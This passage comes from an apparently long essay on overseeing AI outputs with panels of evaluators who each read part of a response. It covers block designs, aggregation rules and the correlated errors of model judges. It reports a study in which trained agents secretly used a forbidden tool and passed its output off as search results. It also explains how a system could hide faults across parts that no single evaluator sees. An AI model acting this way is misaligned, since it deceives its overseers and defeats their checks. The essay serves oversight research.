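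The clearest experimental evidence comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. In their version of the theorem, a worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true value. They trained three small open models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a forbidden tool that returned the correct answers. When the reward depended only on the final result, use of the tool rose from less than 1% to almost 100% in all three models. In 5% to 15% of cases, the trained models also presented the tool's output as ordinary search results.

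The three models still used the forbidden tool 48%, 97% and 25% of the time when the monitor read the full record but did not learn during training. Forbidden use fell to zero when the researchers trained the monitor alongside the agent and had a separate model check its accusations against the record. The experiment is good evidence that models learn in training to exploit what evaluators cannot see, and that a full view alone does not always prevent misbehavior. It did not divide the record among several monitors, so it does not show how well overlapping partial views would have worked.

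### Giving every pair of parts a reader

The simplest remedy for a known dependency between two parts is to give both to the same evaluator, as AQA does with linked exam questions. For dependencies that nobody has anticipated, the panel can make sure that at least one evaluator reads both parts of every possible pair.

Thirteen parts form 78 pairs. An evaluator with four parts sees six pairs, so thirteen evaluators see all 78 if no pair repeats. An arrangement called a *balanced incomplete block design* achieves this. The first evaluator gets parts 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each later evaluator gets the parts numbered one higher than the previous evaluator's, with 1 following 13. The second gets parts 2, 3, 5 and 11, the third gets 3, 4, 6 and 12, and so on.

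This works because of how the first evaluator's parts are spaced. If the thirteen parts are arranged in a circle, going clockwise from one of the first evaluator's parts to another takes between 1 and 12 steps, and each of those distances occurs exactly once. So for any two parts in the circle, exactly one rotation of the first evaluator's pattern contains them both.

Only the eighth of the thirteen evaluators, who receives parts 4, 8, 9 and 11, can see that the tramadol dose is wrong for the patient's kidneys. This evaluator also doesn't see the reassuring sentence in part 1. The other twelve may still approve, and a majority vote would then discard the finding, so the aggregation rule needs some way to handle a fault that only one evaluator reports.

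The evaluators together read 52 parts, four times the length of the response. With views of four parts, no arrangement can cover every pair with less reading. Each part must appear with twelve others, and each view includes only three of them, so every part needs at least four readers. Having several readers also reduces the risk that random lapses will leave a fault within one part unnoticed, but only one evaluator sees both parts of a fault that spans two. If that evaluator notices such faults 80% of the time, the panel's chance of finding one is also 80%. Repeating the arrangement with a different numbering and thirteen new evaluators would double the reading and, if the evaluators' lapses are independent, raise that chance to 96%.

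Three parts are much harder to bring together. Thirteen parts form 286 triples, and each evaluator sees four of those triples. No triple appears twice, because two evaluators never share more than one part, so the panel covers 52 triples and misses 234. One of the missed triples is parts 6, 9 and 13, so nobody would notice the excess paracetamol.

Designs like this are common in large educational surveys. In *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, Gonzalez and Rutkowski explain that giving each student only a fraction of the questions lets a survey cover a whole subject without overburdening anyone. A US adult literacy survey, described in *Sample Block Design*, divided its questions into 13 blocks and printed 26 booklets with three blocks each. Every pair of blocks appeared together in exactly one booklet. Each block also came first,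 in the middle and last equally often, a balance worth copying if evaluators pay less attention to the last part they read.

These surveys estimate what a population knows, and respondents do not have to find contradictions between blocks. They show that the arrangement is practical, but not that evaluators who receive four scattered parts will understand them well enough. They may not, since judges in the film-review experiment often misread fragments even when an expert had chosen them.

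### Random assignment and unpredictability

A simpler method is to give each evaluator four parts at random. The chance that a particular evaluator gets a particular pair is

$$\frac{\binom{11}{2}}{\binom{13}{4}}=\frac{55}{715}=\frac{1}{13}.$$

With thirteen evaluators who receive their parts independently, the chance that at least one of them gets the pair is

$$1-\left(\frac{12}{13}\right)^{13}\approx 0.65.$$

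So random assignment misses about a third of the pairs that the block design would cover with the same amount of reading. To cover a given pair with 95% probability, it would need 38 evaluators, who would together read nearly twelve times the length of the response. With thirteen evaluators, about one random assignment in ten also leaves at least one part unread.

The advantage of randomness is that an AI system cannot plan around it. A system that knows a fixed division can put the two halves of a contradiction in parts that go to different evaluators, as the bank BCCI could when different firms audited different parts of it. The block design prevents this for pairs of parts but not for triples. If the design never changes, the paracetamol in parts 6, 9 and 13 will go undiscovered every time. The system could also use the fact that the evaluator who holds parts 4 and 11 also holds parts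 8 and 9, where a misleading sentence about kidney function would help it most.

Panels can get most of both advantages by keeping the block design and shuffling the part numbers for each response. Each pair of parts still has exactly one reader, but any particular triple now has a 52 in 286 chance (about 18%) of having one. If a system used the same three-part fault in ten plans, there would be about an 87% chance that some evaluator would see all three parts in at least one plan.

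Each response should get a new shuffle after the system has finished writing it. Otherwise training could teach the system to exploit a fixed design, even if nobody told the system about it, because faults in uncovered triples would never lower its reward. Mahran makes the related point that a system trying to pass for a particular weaker one has to know how the weaker one's behaviour looks to the evaluator. Unpredictable views make this harder to learn, although a system that guesses wrongly may not give itself away. Shuffling also cannot help if the system puts its misleading sentence in part 11 with the dose, because every evaluator who sees the dose will also see that sentence.

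### How large should the views be?

Larger views cover more combinations and, if the panel only has to cover every pair of parts, require less reading overall. For example, the thirteen parts could be divided into three groups of five, four and four, with each of three evaluators reading two of the groups. Every pair of parts would then have a reader, and the evaluators together would read twice the length of the response. Dividing the parts into four groups and giving each pair of groups to one of six evaluators also covers every pair of parts.

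| Parts in each view | Evaluators | Total reading, in lengths of the response | Triples that some evaluator sees | Share of all triples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 26 | 6 | 26 | 9% |
| 4 | 13 | 4 | 52 | 18% |
| 6 or 7 | 6 | 3 | 151 | 53% |
| 8 or 9 | 3 | 2 | 206 | 72% |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 286 | 100% |

The last column gives the chance, after a random shuffle, that somebody can see a fault spread over three particular parts. This benefit comes with a drawback, because it is also the chance that somebody who holds parts 4 and 11 has the reassuring sentence in part 1 as well. With views of four parts, the evaluator who could catch the tramadol mistake also sees that sentence 18% of the time. With only three evaluators, the sentence shares a view with both facts 72% of the time, and a single evaluator with a full view always reads it. Larger views also leave more room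 for the halo effect.

The best size therefore depends on which danger is greater. A few large views seem better, and require less reading, when the response comes from an ordinary system that makes honest mistakes and its parts depend heavily on one another. Small views make more sense when persuasive or misleading content is the main worry and most faults involve only one or two parts. A panel could also use both sizes by adding one evaluator who sees the whole response to the thirteen who see four parts each. This would raise the total reading from four to five times the length of the response, and every set of three parts, including the three paracetamol prescriptions, would be seen together by at least one evaluator. However, the evaluator with the full view would have no protection from misleading content in the plan.

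## Combining verdicts from evaluators who saw different things

Suppose the eighth evaluator, the only one with both part 4 and part 11, notices that the tramadol dose is wrong for the patient's kidneys and fails the treatment plan. The other twelve find nothing wrong with their parts, so under a majority vote the plan passes by 12 to 1.

The twelve evaluators who passed the plan would have done so whether or not it contained the contradiction, because none of them had both parts. Their votes are therefore no evidence about the dose, yet a majority vote gives each of them as much weight as the one evaluator who had both. Twelve votes against one would be good evidence that the one was mistaken if all thirteen had judged the same thing.

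To compare aggregation rules, suppose each evaluator mistakenly fails a sound view 5% of the time (a *false alarm*), and an evaluator who sees both halves of a contradiction fails the plan 80% of the time. Suppose also that the evaluators' mistakes are independent. If all thirteen read the whole plan and kept those rates, a majority would reject 99.3% of plans with a contradiction. If only one of them sees both halves, a majority rejects about 1 in 100,000 such plans, because at least six others must also raise false alarms.

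### The weakest link, averages and second readers

The weakest-link rule rejects a plan if any evaluator fails it, so it catches the mistake whenever the eighth evaluator does. Including false alarms from the others, it rejects 89% of faulty plans. But a sound plan passes only if all thirteen evaluators avoid a false alarm, and $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$, so the rule also rejects 49% of sound plans. Reducing that to 5% would require each evaluator to raise a false alarm on only about one view in 250. Adding evaluators makes the problem worse, which is also why the percentile rule in Ought's experiment depended on how many people judged each step.

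Averaging or summing passes and fails amounts to counting the fails and deciding how many to tolerate. Tolerating none is the weakest-link rule. Tolerating one reduces the share of sound plans rejected to 14%, but it also reduces the share of faulty plans rejected to 39%. Most of those faulty plans are rejected by luck, because the eighth evaluator's correct fail has no effect unless another evaluator raises a false alarm.

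Averaging marks out of ten doesn't help much, because it can hide a serious fault. If twelve evaluators give a plan 9 and another gives it 1, the average falls from 9 to 8.4, a drop that slight clumsiness could also cause. If forty evaluators give a longer plan 9 and another gives it 1, the average falls only to 8.8, so an AI system could dilute a serious fault by adding harmless pages. Adding up penalty points avoids the dilution, but then many trivial complaints about a long plan can outweigh one dangerous dose in a short one.

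Escalation works better on these figures. When an evaluator fails a view, a second reader gets the same four parts, and the plan fails only if the second reader agrees. A false alarm then requires two mistakes about the same view, which happens 0.25% of the time. Sound plans need an average of 0.65 extra readings of a four-part view, which raises the total reading from 4 to about 4.2 times the length of the plan. The last two columns of the table assume that 3% of plans are faulty, or 30 in every 1,000.

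| Rule | Sound plans rejected | Faulty plans rejected | Rejections per 1,000 plans | Of those, faulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority | about 0% | about 0% | 0 | 0 |
| At least two fails | 14% | 39% | 143 | 12 |
| Weakest link | 49% | 89% | 499 | 27 |
| Escalation to a second reader | 3% | 65% | 51 | 20 |

Escalation gives a faulty plan a second chance to pass. Sending the second reader the reason for the fail helps, because checking that part 4 gives a clearance of 24 and part 11 an ordinary dose is much easier than noticing it. If second readers confirmed 95% of real faults, the rule would reject 77% of faulty plans. However, a persuasive explanation could also lead the second reader to confirm a false alarm. The second reader also needs both parts, because someone who received only part 11 would see an ordinary dose and overrule a correct objection.

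### Sensors that send short messages

Engineers have studied a similar problem since at least 1981, when Tenney and Sandell, in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended statistical detection theory to sensors in different places. The early applications were military. For example, several radars might each have to report whether they had detected an aircraft without sending all their data to headquarters. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, gives a general version. Sensor $i$ observes $Y_i$ and uses a rule $\gamma_i$ to turn it into one of a few possible messages, $u_i = \gamma_i(Y_i)$. A *fusion centre* receives the messages and makes the final decision. The problem is to choose all the rules together so that the final decision is wrong as rarely as possible, or does as little harm as possible when some errors are worse than others.

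For a panel of evaluators, $Y_i$ is what evaluator $i$ reads, $u_i$ is their verdict of pass or fail, and the fusion centre is the integrator. Let $f_i$ be the probability that evaluator $i$ fails a sound plan (their false-alarm rate) and $d_i$ the probability that they fail a faulty one. If the verdicts are independent once we know whether the plan is faulty, each fail multiplies the odds of a fault by $d_i/f_i$, and each pass multiplies them by $(1-d_i)/(1-f_i)$. The best aggregation rule multiplies these factors and compares the result with a threshold. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) expresses this rule as a weighted sum of the verdicts, with weights that depend on each sensor's rates of false alarms and misses.

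If the tramadol mistake were the only possible fault, a fail from the eighth evaluator would multiply the odds by $0.80/0.05 = 16$. A fail from anyone else would multiply them by $0.05/0.05 = 1$, so the integrator should ignore everyone else.

In practice, the integrator doesn't know where a fault might be. Suppose that a faulty plan has one contradiction, which is equally likely to be in any of the thirteen views. If exactly one evaluator fails the plan, there is a 1 in 13 chance that the contradiction would be in that evaluator's view, where the fail counts for 16. Otherwise it would be in the view of someone who passed the plan, which counts for $0.20/0.95 \approx 0.21$. The fail therefore multiplies the odds by

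$$\frac{16 + 12 \times 0.21}{13} \approx 1.4.$$

If 3% of plans are faulty, one fail raises the probability of a fault only to about 4%, and two fails raise it to 7.5%. Rejecting a plan after a single fail would therefore make sense only if accepting a faulty plan were at least 23 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That may be true for a dangerous dose but not for a badly organised discharge summary, so a panel might need different rules for different kinds of fault. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, a single fail would raise the probability of a fault to about 16%.

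Escalation resembles what engineers call a serial arrangement, in which each sensor sends its decision to the next and the last one makes the final decision. Viswanathan and Varshney show that, with two sensors, the best serial arrangement is at least as good as the best parallel one, because the last sensor can combine the verdicts as the fusion centre would have. But as more sensors are added, misses become rarer much more slowly in series than in parallel. So it seems sensible to escalate once, but not through a long chain of readers who each defer to the next.

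### Why one evaluator's best threshold depends on the others

Each evaluator also has to decide how much evidence justifies a fail. A natural measure is the *likelihood ratio*,

$$L_i(Y_i) = \frac{P(Y_i \mid \text{faulty})}{P(Y_i \mid \text{sound})},$$

which is high when the evaluator has seen something much more common in faulty responses. Tenney and Sandell proved for two sensors, and later work extended to any number, that it is enough for each sensor to compare this ratio with a fixed threshold. The result applies when there are two possibilities, such as faulty and sound, and the observations are *conditionally independent*. This means that, once we know which possibility is true, one sensor's observation gives no further information about another's.

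The right threshold is hard to find because it depends on what the other evaluators do. Suppose two evaluators with conditionally independent evidence use the weakest-link rule, and that evaluator 1 would fail a response alone if $L_1 > t$. On the panel, evaluator 1's verdict matters only when evaluator 2 passes the response, since otherwise it fails anyway. A pass from evaluator 2 is evidence that the response is sound, so evaluator 1 should now fail it only if

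$$L_1 > t \times \frac{1-f_2}{1-d_2}.$$

If evaluator 2 has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 80% of faults, this factor is 4.75, so evaluator 1 should demand almost five times as much evidence as when working alone. If evaluator 2 catches only 30%, the factor is about 1.4. If the rule instead rejects a response only when both evaluators fail it, evaluator 1's verdict matters only after evaluator 2 has failed it. The factor becomes $f_2/d_2 = 1/16$, so even a slight suspicion may justify a fail. Giving evaluators good advice about how strict to be therefore requires knowing the aggregation rule and how strict their colleagues are.

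Even identical sensors may need different thresholds. Tenney and Sandell give an example in which it is disastrous for two sensors to be wrong at once, so the sensors should use different thresholds to make it likely that at least one is right. Tsitsiklis considers this example somewhat artificial but points to a more natural one. In practice, giving identical sensors the same threshold usually reduces performance only slightly, and the loss becomes negligible with many sensors. With a shared threshold, the best aggregation rule is to reject after a certain number of fails. Viswanathan and Varshney report that rejecting after a single fail, as the weakest-link rule does, is not optimal when there are many such sensors. That result assumes that all the sensors can detect the same fault, but only one member of the thirteen-person panel can detect the tramadol mistake.

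### When the observations depend on each other

Without conditional independence, thresholds may no longer work. In an example from Tsitsiklis, two sensors see the same number from 1 to 4, and higher numbers are stronger evidence of a fault. One reports whether the number is 1 or 2, and the other reports whether it is 1 or 3. The fusion centre can work out the number from these two reports. It could not always do so if each sensor reported only whether the number was above some threshold. Reporting whether the number is 1 or 3 is therefore more useful to the fusion centre than a threshold report, even though it is a poor verdict on whether there is a fault.

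In a more extreme case, the simplified treatment plan from the discussion of cross-part faults, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever either evaluator sees. No threshold can make their verdicts useful, so they have to report the clearance and the dose instead.

Nobody could discover this solution by improving one evaluator's instructions at a time. If the dose evaluator always answers "pass", nothing the clearance evaluator reports can help, and vice versa. Engineers often search for good rules by adjusting one sensor at a time, and Tsitsiklis warns that this can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best.

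Checking every combination of rules quickly becomes impractical. Suppose each of two sensors has 20 possible observations and can send only two messages. With thresholds, there are 21 sensible rules for each sensor and 441 pairs of rules. Without thresholds, each sensor has $2^{20}$ possible rules, for about a trillion pairs. Even for two sensors that send one bit each, the general problem is *NP-complete*, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal. Many practical cases may still be much easier.

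Evaluators of an AI system's response should therefore sometimes report facts instead of verdicts. A hospital could have one evaluator record the clearance and another record each drug and its dose, then have a program apply the prescribing rules. Someone must first know which facts matter. The reports might not have to be long. Tsitsiklis mentions numerical results in which four or five possible messages per sensor performed nearly as well as sending all the data. Those calculations assumed conditional independence, so they support short marking scales more for ordinary faults than for contradictions.

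### Specialists who can only rule answers out

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it is not heart disease. They ask whether answers like this are enough to measure an AI system's accuracy.

The method uses multiple-choice questions with $K$ options, each of which belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the right answer lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Let $q$ be the share of "no" cases in which the AI system did not choose the ruled-out option.

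A correct system never chooses an option that a specialist has rightly ruled out. An incorrect one does so with probability $1/(K-1)$, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the $K-1$ wrong options. If $A$ is the system's accuracy, then $1-q = (1-A)/(K-1)$, and so

$$A = (K-1)q - (K-2).$$

Suppose there are four options and 1,000 answers of "not my field", and the system avoids the excluded option 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.70$. The standard error is

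$$3\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.028,$$

compared with about 0.014 if the organiser knew the right answer to all 1,000 questions. Equal precision would take $1 + (K-2)/A \approx 3.9$ times as many labels, or about 3,900. The "yes" answers reduce this cost. With four options, 1,000 "no" answers come with about 333 "yes" answers, and an estimate that combines both has a standard error of about 0.019.

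The penalty grows with the number of options and is worse for weak systems. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, the organiser would need 71 times as many labels.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on questions with known answers and generated the specialists' responses from those answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions across many subjects, GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% when they checked every answer. Using 300 "no" labels, they estimated 77.0%, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Combining 300 full labels with 2,700 "no" labels gave 78.0%, with a typical error of 1.8 points, while full labels alone gave 78.3%, with an error of 2.4 points. The combined estimate was less accurate on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it was 65.1%, compared with 59.5% from the full check. That test used only 120 full labels. Across five tests, the combined estimate differed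 from the full check by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for full labels alone.

They also tried tasks whose options matched real specialisms more closely. For medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, "no" labels alone gave an accuracy of 68.8% and full labels gave 70.4%, each with a typical error of about one point. For Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, "no" labels alone gave 10.8% with a typical error of 16 points, which is almost useless, and full labels gave 19.4% with an error of 7 points. The formula predicts this difficulty because the task had many options and the model was usually wrong.

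Yin and colleagues then used the labels to guide two programs that automatically design AI agents. On three tests, the resulting agents beat several designed by hand. The correction formula did not help consistently. One of the programs, ADAS, scored 67.8% on the medical abstracts with the corrected accuracy and 61.6% with $q$, but on GPQA it scored 42.4% with the corrected accuracy and 47.2% with $q$. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the correction magnifying random errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the formula ranks any set of candidates in the same order as $q$ does. Random variation between searches, or the way ADAS responds to the size of a score, may also have contributed.

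No human specialists took part, so the experiments do not show how specialists' mistakes would affect the estimate. The effect could be large. If specialists in the four-option example wrongly said that 10% of the cases in their own field were outside it, the estimated accuracy would fall from 0.70 to about 0.64.

In "partitioned supervision", these specialists each have limited knowledge but can read the entire question, so the name does not refer to splitting a response. They don't need to see the AI system's answer, which protects them from being persuaded by it. But the method applies only to tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't be used to evaluate a treatment plan.

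The method also measures only average accuracy, so it can't confirm that any one answer is right. In the example, an answer that avoids the excluded option has only a 78% chance of being right, up from 70%. A hospital could use the average accuracy to choose between two AI systems, but not to decide whether a particular patient should take a drug.

A similar approach could estimate how often an AI system contradicts itself. Suppose a hospital had 5,000 AI-written treatment plans of thirteen parts each, which gives 78 pairs of parts per plan, and evaluators read one random pair from each plan. If ten of those pairs contained real contradictions, the average plan would contain about $78 \times 10/5000 \approx 0.16$ contradictory pairs, with a standard error of about 0.05. Evaluators would have read only about 15% of the material. A second reader would have to check every objection, because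 a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 250 false alarms alongside the ten real contradictions. The other 77 pairs in each plan would remain unchecked.

### Working out how reliable each evaluator is

The calculations above take the evaluators' rates of false alarms and missed faults as given. In practice somebody has to measure them, often without knowing which verdicts were right. The usual method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each evaluator's reliability from how often that evaluator agrees with the others.

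Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion*, study a simple version in which each evaluator answers yes or no and is right with probability $(1+s_i)/2$. The skill $s_i$ is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses. Let $c_{ij}$ be the rate at which two evaluators agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If their errors are independent,

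$$c_{ij} = s_i s_j.$$

With three evaluators, we can solve for each skill. Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. Then $c_{12} = 0.48$, $c_{13} = 0.40$ and $c_{23} = 0.30$, and

$$s_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30} = 0.64.$$

So $s_1 = 0.8$, and evaluator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for evaluator 2 and 75% for evaluator 3. The calculation assumes the evaluators are better than chance, because three who were always wrong would agree as often as three who were always right.

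This works only if the evaluators judge some of the same things. Two evaluators with $c_{12} = 0.48$ might have skills of 0.8 and 0.6, or of 0.96 and 0.5, and their verdicts can't be used to tell which. Even a large group can have this problem. Suppose the evaluators fall into two camps, and each shares items only with members of the other camp. Multiplying every skill in one camp by 1.2 and dividing every skill in the other by 1.2 would leave the product of skills the same for every pair that shares items. Ma and colleagues prove that the skills can be recovered if and only if no connected group of evaluators divides into two camps in this way. The skill of an evaluator who shares no items with anyone can't be recovered either.

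If the treatment plan goes to four evaluators with separate pages, the organiser therefore learns nothing from their agreement. The thirteen-person block design is better, because any two of its evaluators have exactly one part in common. If they gave a separate verdict on each part, the organiser could estimate their reliability on single parts after enough plans. But only one evaluator sees each pair of parts, so there is no second verdict on whether the two contradict each other, and someone who is good at judging single parts may be poor at noticing that two of them conflict. The organiser could repeat the design with new evaluators and shuffle everyone's places between plans, so that many different people judged the same pairs.

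The estimates also need plenty of shared items. If evaluators 2 and 3 had only 100 items in common, $c_{23}$ could easily come out as 0.20 instead of 0.30. Evaluator 1 would then appear to be right 99% of the time instead of 90%. Real data are often sparse. In one crowdsourcing dataset that Ma and colleagues describe, the 177 workers shared tasks with fewer than three others on average.

Once the evaluators' skills are known, the best way to combine independent verdicts on the same item is a weighted vote, where each evaluator's weight is the logarithm of the odds that they are right. Someone who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so the first evaluator's vote counts twice as much as the second's. These weights would not help with the treatment plan, because the other twelve evaluators could all be excellent and never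 have seen the contradiction. An evaluator's weight has to depend on what they read as well as how skilled they are.

Model judges can easily be made to overlap by having every judge rate everything. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates each judge's reliability on each quality, such as relevance or coherence, from the judges' ratings alone. On a five-point scale, the full Dawid–Skene method estimates a table of 25 probabilities for each judge. AGORA treats the scale as ordered and needs only five numbers, so it can reach the same accuracy with several times fewer items. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated more closely with human ratings than those of the other methods tested. Ahn also notes that the most reliable judge of one quality can be among the least reliable on another, which suggests measuring reliability separately for doses, blood tests and discharge plans. But Ahn's judges all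 rate every item in full, so the results do not show how well the method would work with partial views. The method also assumes, as Dawid and Skene's does, that judges' errors are independent, so judges who share a mistake will look more reliable than they are.

Parts with known verdicts, like AQA's pre-marked answers, can replace overlap. If an organiser mixes prepared views into each evaluator's work, the evaluator's verdicts on them measure reliability directly, even if nobody else sees the same parts. To measure how well evaluators find contradictions, the organiser must include both halves of a contradiction in some prepared views. A prepared view with just the tramadol dose would test only whether the evaluator can recognise an ordinary dose.

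With a hundred views containing planted contradictions, an estimated detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of about four percentage points. False alarms are rarer, and measuring their rate takes more data. With a hundred sound views, an estimated false-alarm rate of 5% would have a standard error of about two points, which matters when thirteen evaluators' false alarms add up. About 500 sound views would reduce that to one point.

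Evaluators may also recognise planted faults, or find them easier to catch than real ones. A pharmacist who catches 80% of the dosing errors a colleague invented might catch far fewer of those that an AI system has learned to make look reasonable. Real faults confirmed by escalation would be better test material, but they would leave out faults that every reader missed.

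## Errors that evaluators share however the response is divided

A second reader for each pair of parts would raise the chance of catching a cross-part fault from 80% to 96%, but only if the two readers' lapses are independent. In practice, evaluators tend to miss the same faults. They may have read the same misleading material, such as the sentence in part 1 of the treatment plan, or they may share a weakness, such as not knowing the prescribing rule for tramadol. Splitting a response can keep misleading material from some evaluators, but it doesn't remove a shared weakness. Four copies of a model that doesn't know the tramadol rule will miss the dose whichever parts they receive.

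### When more votes help

The usual argument for having many evaluators goes back to the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to people voting on a question with two possible answers. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a jury of three, 90% in a jury of nine, and 98% in a jury of twenty-five.

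The theorem needs the same conditional independence as the results on sensors. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this requires the votes to have no common cause more recent than the truth. Jurors in a courtroom all hear the same evidence, which is a more recent common cause of their votes. As the jury grows, its accuracy therefore approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

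Separate views loosen that limit, but they may not make the evidence as varied as it looks. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) model the correlation between two human judges using properties of the evidence and the judges. They highlight correlation among the pieces of evidence as an important factor. Thirteen parts written by one AI system may be strongly correlated in this way. If the system writes everything in the same assured tone, evaluators who read different pages could still form the same impression.

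### Counting effective votes

Suppose $k$ evaluators judge the same item, each with an error of variance $s^2$, and the mean correlation between two evaluators' errors is $c$. The variance of their average error is $s^2(1+(k-1)c)/k$. The average of $n$ independent evaluators would have variance $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}.$$

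The algebra is the same as for one examiner's correlated errors across questions, except that $c$ is now the correlation between different evaluators' errors on the same item. Nine evaluators are equivalent to nine independent ones if $c=0$, five if $c=0.1$, and about 2.2 if $c=0.39$. As $k$ grows, the equivalent number approaches $1/c$, so with a correlation of 0.39 even a thousand evaluators would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

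### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these datasets, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. On a fourth test, RewardBench, which had fixed answers, the models chose the better of two AI responses. Each test had 1,000 items.

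Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, at the same rates but independently of each other, to find out how well independent judges would have done. The simulation treated easy, medium and hard items differently, so that errors the judges had in common only because an item was hard would not be mistaken for a shared weakness.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
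|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI (main) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of those.

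Better ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Rewording the instructions left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

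The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can pick out the best judge without knowing the answers. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Some of the shared errors are also debatable. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, since the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

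Kohli also reports that people supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. These figures come from simulated panels. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the pooled answers of the hundred people, as if they were the votes of ten interchangeable annotators. Using ten instead of nine makes little difference. A bigger problem is that the "correct" answer is whatever most of those same people chose. If most of them shared a misconception, a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. The comparison can't detect errors that most people share, so it is not good evidence that people have fewer blind spots in common than models do.

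### Newer models and different families

More recent judges are not obviously more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the three models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the same vendors' more expensive models, the share was 94.8%. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so many were doubtful cases. With a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%.

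Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the mean correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs all crossed company lines. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may not matter much. If two evaluators miss a fault with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their misses have correlation $c$, then

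$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + c\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two evaluators who each miss 20% of faults would both miss 4% if their misses were independent. If their misses have a correlation of $c=0.4$, they both miss 10.4%, so adding the second evaluator raises the detection rate from 80% to about 90% rather than 96%. Reducing $c$ to 0.3 lowers the joint misses to 8.8%. Reducing each evaluator's misses to 15%, with $c$ still at 0.4, lowers them to 7.4%.

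Gorbett and colleagues found shared errors in fifteen open models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

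A panel with few effective votes can outperform all of its members, but it can also do worse than the best one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which validates labels for online shopping, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt worth about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

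### Judges that favour their own family

Model judges may also share a preference for a particular model's responses. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge one another's responses to 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own responses.

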